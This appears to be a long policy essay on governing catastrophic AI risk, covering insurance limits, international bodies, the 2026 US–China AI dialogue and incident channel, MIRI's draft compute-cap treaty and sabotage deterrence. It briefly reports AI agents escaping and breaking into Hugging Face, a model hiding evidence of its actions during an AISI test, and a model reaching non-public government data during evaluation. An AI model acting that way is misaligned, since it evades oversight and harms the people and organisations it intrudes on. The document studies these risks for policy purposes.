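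Most of these policies belong to ordinary businesses that use AI, so the exclusions don't directly affect frontier developers. But the victims of an escaped AI agent would be ordinary businesses, and their own insurance might not cover the damage.

Frontier developers have never had much insurance. CSIS reports that OpenAI's coverage is limited to roughly $300 million, less than a thousandth of what the example requires. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. A few specialist insurers sell AI policies, and some ask about the customer's safeguards first, but they cover at most $25–50 million per customer.

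| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported insurance |
| $15.5 billion | Total available after a US nuclear accident |
| $100 billion a year | Limit on payouts under the US terrorism insurance programme, which the government backs |
| $125 billion | Damage from Hurricane Katrina |
| $16 trillion | Estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States |

A law that required far more cover than anyone would sell would amount to a ban, and a legislature that wants a ban should vote for one openly. Weil says that a company that can't afford the premium for a dangerous practice should change the practice. This is reasonable when the insurer has judged the practice to be dangerous, but less so when the insurer has refused to assess it. CSIS suggests that the government prepare to cover the largest losses itself, as it does for terrorism.

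### What a premium leaves out

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and nobody has records of AI catastrophes. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost and reactors before any had melted down. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and they can charge extra for uncertainty. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation, which would at least help insurers price smaller losses.

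Losses from AI may also come all at once. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and will hardly ever see more than 25 claims. If all the customers depend on the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. CSIS says that no insurer has yet found a credible price for this risk.

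Even under strict liability, victims also have to prove whose AI system harmed them. Weil and Arnold think this will generally be feasible. In July, OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face reported its break-in. A less forthcoming developer might have stayed silent, and the evidence would have been in its own records. Mythos 5 tried to hide evidence of its actions in AISI's test. An agent running on stolen or published weights might leave nothing that links it to its developer.

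Competitive insurance premiums and bond prices will not include the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect, and an insurer or investor who ignores the risk ends up no worse off than one who accounts for it. The same is broadly true of any disaster that would bankrupt the insurer. Weil accepts this and wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and public officials to oversee the risks that premiums leave out.

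Weil adds that many precautions, such as protecting the weights, containing agents during tests and monitoring what they do, help prevent both small and large losses. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since the weak safeguards and poor containment behind it could also lead to something far worse. But not all precautions do both. A 60-day wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one might lower the risk of catastrophe but hardly change the number of ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little reason to require it.

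## International bodies and the US–China talks

Insurance premiums, licences and waiting periods all depend on national law, which has little power over models trained abroad. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. Even a very strict Australian AI law would not have governed the exercise.

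People who want an international body for AI often have in mind an existing organisation, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the International Atomic Energy Agency. These two do different jobs, and each had advantages that an AI body might lack.

### The usual models

Scientists assess published studies for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The process is slow and softens some of the wording, but a government that has approved every line can't easily dispute the science afterwards. A full round of reports takes about six years, and in that time AI training runs that grow fivefold a year would become more than 15,000 times larger. An AI panel would also have trouble getting evidence, because much of it belongs to the companies. When METR reported on Anthropic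 in November, it had to leave out most of what it found informative.

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. It can't fine anyone, and a country may depart from a standard if it notifies the organisation. The pressure to comply comes from other countries, which can reject a foreign aircraft's safety certificate if it doesn't meet the minimum standards. In 2021, for example, the American regulator stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States until Mexico improved its oversight. Governments could apply similar pressure on AI by keeping poorly tested foreign models off their markets. That would work for commercial products, but not for an escaped agent, which doesn't need a government's permission to enter a country as an airline does. There is also no test of controllability yet that a standard could require.

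The precedents for warnings between governments are mostly nuclear. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 for almost three days, and by then a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another of accidents whose radiation could cross a border. Fallout makes this duty easier to enforce because it eventually exposes a government that keeps quiet. By contrast, a country that finds an AI agent in its computers may see only an intruder, with no sign of whether a person sent it.

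Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. They know roughly how much to look for, because 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. The agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. This has not always worked. North Korea, for example, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

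Critics of the nuclear comparison usually object that software is easier to hide than plutonium, a problem that counting chips would partly solve. Judging by the history, I think the bigger difficulty is political. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspections compulsory for countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France choose which of their own sites to open. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, which have the strongest developers, and either could veto a Security Council resolution against itself.

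CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the model for building AI jointly. Its member countries share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone, and it publishes its results. It spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, which Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in about two weeks. CERN has no commercial rivals, but a joint AI laboratory would be one more competitor unless governments stopped the others. If they did, whoever ran the laboratory would have enormous power. A smaller laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid both problems, but it would need access to frontier models that other organizations own.

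### What exists so far

Most of the existing bodies gather evidence or hold meetings. None of them can compel a company or a government to do anything.

| Body | What it does | Who takes part | Recent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | More than 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries | Second edition in February 2026 |
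| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarises the evidence each year | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity | General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments and others together to talk | All UN members | First meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Compares and develops testing methods | Government testers, including AISI and CAISI | New name in December 2025 |
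| AI summits | Produce declarations and company pledges | Varies | New Delhi in February 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Would promote cooperation and shared access to AI | Proposed by China in July 2025, with Shanghai as its base | AI partnerships between China and 28 countries in July 2026 |

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing to an IPCC for AI. Its experts don't need governments to approve each line, so they can publish every year, but this also makes the report easier for governments to ignore. The UN panel is weaker than its name suggests, because its mandate excludes policy recommendations and military AI. The United States voted against the appointment of its members.

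The institutes' network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without the word "safety". Its work is useful because a standard needs an agreed way of testing. But the network has only the access to AI systems that its members have in their own countries, and China isn't a member.

China attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Later summits have focused more on investment and access to AI.

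China's proposed organisation seems aimed largely at countries that want more access. Asia Times reports that most of China's 28 new partners are in the Global South. The organisation could spread good practice, but China's proposal gives it no power to inspect anyone.

The American government opposes anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. For now, any shared restraint on the leading developers would therefore have to come directly from Washington and Beijing.

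### How the US–China talks began

The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mostly as a way to stabilise relations, somewhat like its earlier climate talks with the United States, while American officials treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

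Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached when the paper was written. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

The talks resumed in 2026, and Trump and Xi had met three times by the end of November.

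| Date in 2026 | What the governments announced | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | China: the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI | |
| September, trade talks in the United States | China: a first dialogue on AI took place | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: a framework for the dialogue was on paper |
| September, Washington | Both: a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Trump: reluctant to add new guardrails |
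| November, Shenzhen | China: Xi called for coordination on AI safety | Trump: "minimum guardrails"; Bessent: humans in military decisions |

Neither government has published a signed agreement on AI. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) notes that the two sides signed nothing on guardrails in May. *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026) cites the Japanese news agency Kyodo for Bessent's remark about a framework on paper. The remark could refer to a draft. In September each government issued its own statement, so the commitments are public and political but not part of a treaty.

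### Two accounts of one agreement

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese statements from September, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council used "AI" where the White House used "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the State Council said it would take place in November.

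According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published the same weekend by China's state news agency, Xinhua, still uses "AI". The difference in wording matters little if SI is just Trump's new name for AI in general, but it could matter if an official later claimed that the escape of an agent of ordinary ability was not an SI incident.

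The two governments have held at least one AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first had taken place during the latest trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which explains why both statements refer to a "next" exchange. It is unclear whether the November round happened. On 17 November, EconoTimes wrote that the governments had not announced a separate date, and a week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as set for that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that does not adequately replace a working session between people who understand model testing.

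### What "minimum guardrails" means

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump, who told NBC after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least that much. He added that they had not gone into the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor any new agreement on AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI stays under human control. Trump told the wider summit that day that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Since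 Trump favours minimum guardrails but opposes global rules, he might accept a voluntary arrangement or one that binds only the two countries.

Bessent described a more specific understanding the next day. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human. A drone that picked its own target in a small skirmish would break the broad version but might comply with the narrow one. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes neither version, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would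 work.

Even the broad version would do little about accidents like those of July, in which no military was involved.

### A warning channel without a threshold

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the year. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but neither the US nor China has announced who would answer, and it is unclear which incidents would justify using it, as Berkowitz (2026) observed in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. EconoTimes found the same gaps in November and cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

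Governments can't warn each other about an AI incident any faster than companies inform them. If agents like OpenAI's had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have seen a large, coordinated intrusion from American servers. A prompt call from Washington might have calmed them, but Washington could have called only if it knew about the intrusion. Hugging Face noticed the real attack before OpenAI did, and US state laws give developers days to report an incident.

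The Chinese officials would also have to believe the call, even though a government behind a deliberate attack would call it an accident too. A useful warning may also reveal how capable a secret model is or which security hole it used, so the caller's government might well prefer to wait and hope that nobody noticed.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Washington think tank IAPS, deals with some of this by adding routine work around the channel. The two countries would agree on definitions, regularly exchange information about risks and incidents, set notification procedures, and review each incident together afterwards. The joint review seems the most valuable part, because a claim that an incident was an accident is easier to believe if each side expects to show the other some evidence later.

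Chinese commentators are asking similar questions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the November round decide what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. Bessent described an overlapping agenda in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping decisions under human control (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

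They disagree about where this should lead. The Chinese commentary also calls for more countries to have a voice in AI governance, which is the move towards global governance that Kratsios rejects. This disagreement could keep the bilateral talks from growing into a world body.

### Does talking come first, or instead?

The two governments should start with talks partly because nothing else is possible yet, according to supporters of this approach. A binding rule against losing control of a model needs a definition of losing control, and the two governments don't share one. *China US launch AI dialogue* quotes a Chinese expert who calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow subjects, such as technical exchanges on safety tests, exercises based on imagined accidents, and a shared vocabulary. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, would use the International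 AI Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, and begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists, because neither government wants that.

Starting there is sensible diplomacy, but it delays discussion of loss of control, which belongs under malfunction. Still, officials who have learned to share information about an AI-assisted hack by criminals could use the same contacts for a hack that no person ordered.

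Governments have also sometimes turned soft commitments into firm requirements. In 1985, they signed a convention on the ozone layer that required no cuts in the chemicals damaging it. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required cuts and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. On a smaller scale, California legally required safety frameworks from the largest AI developers the year after the companies' promises in Seoul.

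Climate change is a counterexample. The IPCC published its first report in 1990 and countries signed a climate convention in 1992, yet annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level. Critics complain that meetings and reports let governments look busy while putting off costly decisions. The same could happen with AI, and there may be far less time to act. The US–China dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

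Summits and dialogues also take up the time of the few officials who understand the subject. A government with ten such people can send them to Geneva, New Delhi and Shenzhen, or have them write incident rules at home. I don't think anyone has measured how much time this takes, but the loss must be noticeable at small testing institutes.

The ozone talks had some advantages that the AI talks lack. Governments knew which chemicals to cut, manufacturers were developing substitutes, and no country expected to gain a military advantage by making more refrigerants. Washington and Beijing both regard AI as a source of military and economic power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips, including those that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

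The meeting went ahead anyway, which is mildly encouraging. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, and Bessent, who leads the American side, also negotiates tariffs. This link gives the dialogue regular access to senior officials, which the Geneva channel lacked, but it also means that a dispute over soybeans or chips could suspend the only talks meant to keep an accident from becoming a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up because they could keep disputes from escalating.

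The incident channel is worth having even if the pessimists are right about everything else, because it takes few resources and a misunderstood accident could be disastrous. Its progress is also easy to judge. By the time Trump and Xi meet again, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, the two governments could have named its staff, agreed on a short list of reportable incidents and rehearsed a call. These steps would not limit what American or Chinese companies may train, and neither government has offered to negotiate such a limit.

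## A treaty to cap or halt AI training

The United States and China might both prefer that nobody build superintelligence yet, but still race to build it. A game with invented payoffs shows why. Two states each choose to stop or race, and the table gives the payoff to one of them.

| This state's choice | If the rival stops | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A state scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if neither had raced. The 0 for being left behind reflects a common fear. Goldstein and Salib, who think the race is a mistake, write that coming second could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with overwhelming AI-powered weapons.

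Racing alone may also end in catastrophe. If it does so with probability p, and a catastrophe is worth 0, racing alone is worth 4(1 − p) on average. Once p is above 25%, this is less than 3, so a state does better to stop if its rival stops. It still does better to race if its rival races, which makes trust the main problem. If the rival will stop with probability s, and the 1 for racing together already allows for the danger, stopping is better when

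3s > 4(1 − p)s + (1 − s)

which simplifies to s > 1 ÷ (4p). With a 40% chance of catastrophe, a state should stop only if it is more than 62.5% sure that its rival will.

The 25% figure assumes that a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race. A government that assigned human extinction a value of −20 would prefer that both it and its rival stop once the risk passed about 4%. It would still want proof that the rival had stopped. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President Vance as saying he didn't know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause.

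### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI made the most detailed attempt to solve this problem by drafting a treaty of 15 articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

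The United States and China would join first. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would gain a couple of years. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body below it would run the inspections, and in an emergency its director could change the thresholds for 30 days without asking the council. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because normally only members could buy AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best chips, could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

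| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

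The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The 16,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach it in less than two days. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs either, so they chose a limit slightly below the compute used to train models they considered safe, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

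MIRI admits that it is gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP will be too little to build a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins. Its researchers imagined the treaty starting one to two years after they wrote. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ when they wrote. If methods become 20 times as efficient each year, as MIRI has forecast elsewhere, it will achieve what would have taken 4 × 10²⁶, close to the largest training run known in 2025. The right limit therefore depends heavily on the date, and a treaty signed in 2027 might need a much lower one.

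Each country would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than a hobbyist spends. They can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would take two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would check what the chips run, and any they couldn't check would stay switched off.

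The 120 days look optimistic for small sites. In the paper's timetable, governments monitor sites with more than 10,000 chips from the first day and those with more than 1,000 by day 10, but take up to two years to find the last groups of 16 to 100 chips.

The treaty would also ban some research, including work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but think this one is necessary. If training became three times as efficient each year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to search people's homes. One invention can also bring several years of progress at once. The treaty would still allow research on narrow uses, such as drug discovery.

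A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory, which seems a serious flaw. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. The draft does encourage both countries to spy on each other's AI projects, and it promises asylum to whistleblowers. A veto would also raise suspicion, but inspections are meant to resolve it.

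A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then require more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions, again only if both members agreed. Any country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. A country leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to do this willingly. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as off switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

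MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual path to the full treaty. It begins with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and with each country tracking its own chips. The two governments would then set up secure channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test the checks together before the full treaty took effect. The incident channel they announced in September 2026 belongs to the second step, though the United States hasn't yet started tracking its own chips, which is part of the first.

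### The price, and an assumption that has aged

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI abilities, giving up America's lead in AI, hurting companies and financial markets, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and giving governments powers they could abuse. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction.

Scher and colleagues keep the treaty's costs down by letting people keep using existing models. When they wrote, those models didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warned that if more capable models could, a treaty would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Such models now seem to exist, since AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. A treaty signed now would therefore have to stop people from using existing models for forbidden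 research, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder to verify than the absence of new training runs.

### A simpler cap and a looser treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed banning AI training above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating it from 10²¹ FLOP up to that limit. The ban also covers possessing and using systems trained above the limit, so taken literally it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. The enforcement provisions are much less detailed. Members would report their own large concentrations of chips, meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold, and later negotiate over an agency to check compliance. The agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

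Miotti's treaty would be easier to sign than MIRI's because it leaves the hardest questions for later. In the game above, though, a state stops only if it is confident that its rival has stopped, and a promise to negotiate about inspectors wouldn't give it that confidence.

A proposal in AI Frontiers would place inspectors inside laboratories and data centres. This wouldn't halt training by itself, though governments could later decide what to forbid, beginning with work that might set off an intelligence explosion. Companies could continue more of their research than under a cap. But inspectors would have to judge which experiments are dangerous without an agreed test for doing so, while enforcing a cap mostly requires measuring computing power. Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. This would remove the fear of coming second,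 but the laboratory could still lose control of what it builds.

### If a state refuses

Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to a country outside the treaty, and could also impose economic sanctions, freeze assets and ban visas. Cutting off sales could work well against a country with no chip industry. It would work less well against China, which already makes some AI chips, and even less well against the United States, where Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Sanctions also take time, and North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of them.

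The draft therefore allows "protective actions" as a last resort. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project over the internet, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member would have to limit the harm to civilians, state its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues put this in writing because they think an explicit threat deters better and is easier to limit.

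"Credible evidence" is the hardest phrase to apply. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. A country that refused to join would also have made no promise to hold back, and few governments would dare to bomb it if it had nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

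Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. A superintelligence could let the state that owns it dominate all the others, or it could escape control and harm them all, so no great power would let a rival build one. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres. If each side expects this, neither has much reason to try to build superintelligence on its own.

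Some physical facts support the deterrence theory. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that frontier data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The game shows what such a threat has to achieve. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability d and puts the racing state back where it would have been had it stopped, at 3 points. Racing alone is then worth

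4(1 − d) + 3d = 4 − d

which is more than 3 unless sabotage is certain to work. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, made the same objection in words: a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. To deter, an attack would have to do extra damage, worth more than (1 − d) ÷ d points. If sabotage works half the time, that is more than 1 point, the whole advantage of racing alone.

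MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It cites Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 but probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. AI developers can also restore a saved copy of a model after an attack. Sabotage would therefore delay a project, and a state that wanted to stop it for good would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the danger of war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't have to be perfect. Even a determined racer would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions.

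The critics also ask when a state should attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at large numbers of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that companies approach this point gradually. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and nobody has said at what share China should intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. But a country knows whether it has attacked a power grid, while an AI company may not know in advance which of its models will be able to replace its researchers.

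A state also has to see what its rival is doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) admit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability requires each side to have enough sight of the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. The second condition conflicts with ordinary security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* accordingly lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM. It is hard to see how a company could leave its computers open to foreign saboteurs and still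 keep out thieves who want its model weights.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that either the United States or China will get far enough ahead to frighten the other into attacking, since they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Delaney, assuming the United States leads, gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America builds superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that China will then do enough damage to delay American AI by six months or more, and a 60% chance that America will then back down. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and they imply only about a 25% chance that all three happen, even though he considers each step more likely than not.

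Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that fear of sabotage could push states towards inspections, which would make everyone safer. MIRI finds this partly circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making or gathering of chips, which outsiders can observe. Threatening sabotage over chips would in effect enforce the central rule of MIRI's treaty.

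### Secret sites and better methods

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about sites with 1,000. At the efficiency they assume, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days and could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That would be a serious violation but still far from the frontier, since the site would need 16 years to match the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4.

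Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100 chips into China. A government that gathered 100,000 of them could match Grok 4's training in about two months. A single site holding that many chips would be easy to spot, so the government would have to divide them among perhaps a hundred sites and train one model across all of them. The treaty's ban on research into such training is meant to keep this difficult. Scher and colleagues also expect that a secret project would need so many people that somebody would reveal it.

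The historical record only partly supports that last argument. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned its scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. But that treaty had no inspectors, and biological weapons can be made without the satellite-visible buildings and large power supply that could expose a big AI training run.

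Illegal research on training methods may be harder to stop than illegal training sites. A better algorithm can fit in a short document, and one person can discover it on permitted hardware. If somebody found a way to train models with a hundredth of today's compute, sites too small to find would become dangerous. MIRI's list of approved methods helps only with training runs that a company has declared.

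### Policing researchers

To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They suggest offering rewards as well as penalties, as governments did after the Cold War, when an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

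But AI agents now do part of this research, and interviews with human researchers may miss that work. MIRI warned that a research ban would be harder to verify if AI that can do AI research became widespread. Officials would have to monitor the agents as well as the researchers, and anyone could run an open-weight model without telling officials.

American courts might also object to a ban on publishing better training methods. Since 1946, US law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have ruled on the question after the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing training methods would affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does.

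The same powers could help an authoritarian government, which would have a list of the country's AI researchers and a legal reason to question them. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that people could control one. For those who doubt it, the case for the treaty is that it would help prevent extinction, and the surveillance is only a harm. Narrow legal powers and shared control would reduce that harm, but the draft treaty gives the final say to only two governments, one of which is already authoritarian.

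### What earlier treaties achieved

| Treaty | Result |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Navies scrapped dozens of large warships, then competed in building cruisers, whose number the treaty didn't limit. Japan left in 1936. |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Most countries never built nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and did, and North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb. |
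| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles under inspection. The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations. |
| START I, 1991 | Both sides cut their deployed nuclear arsenals, with hundreds of inspections in the first few years. |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Members declared 97 production sites and have destroyed most of them. Syria used chemical weapons after joining. |

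This record is better than cynics expect, since rivals who deeply distrusted each other gave up valuable weapons and let foreign inspectors watch. The treaties worked best on large objects that inspectors could count, which makes them a much more encouraging precedent for limits on chips than for limits on research. Under the naval treaty, warship builders moved to a type of ship that it left unrestricted. AI developers could similarly respond to a narrow cap on training by putting more effort into run-time reasoning or new kinds of hardware.

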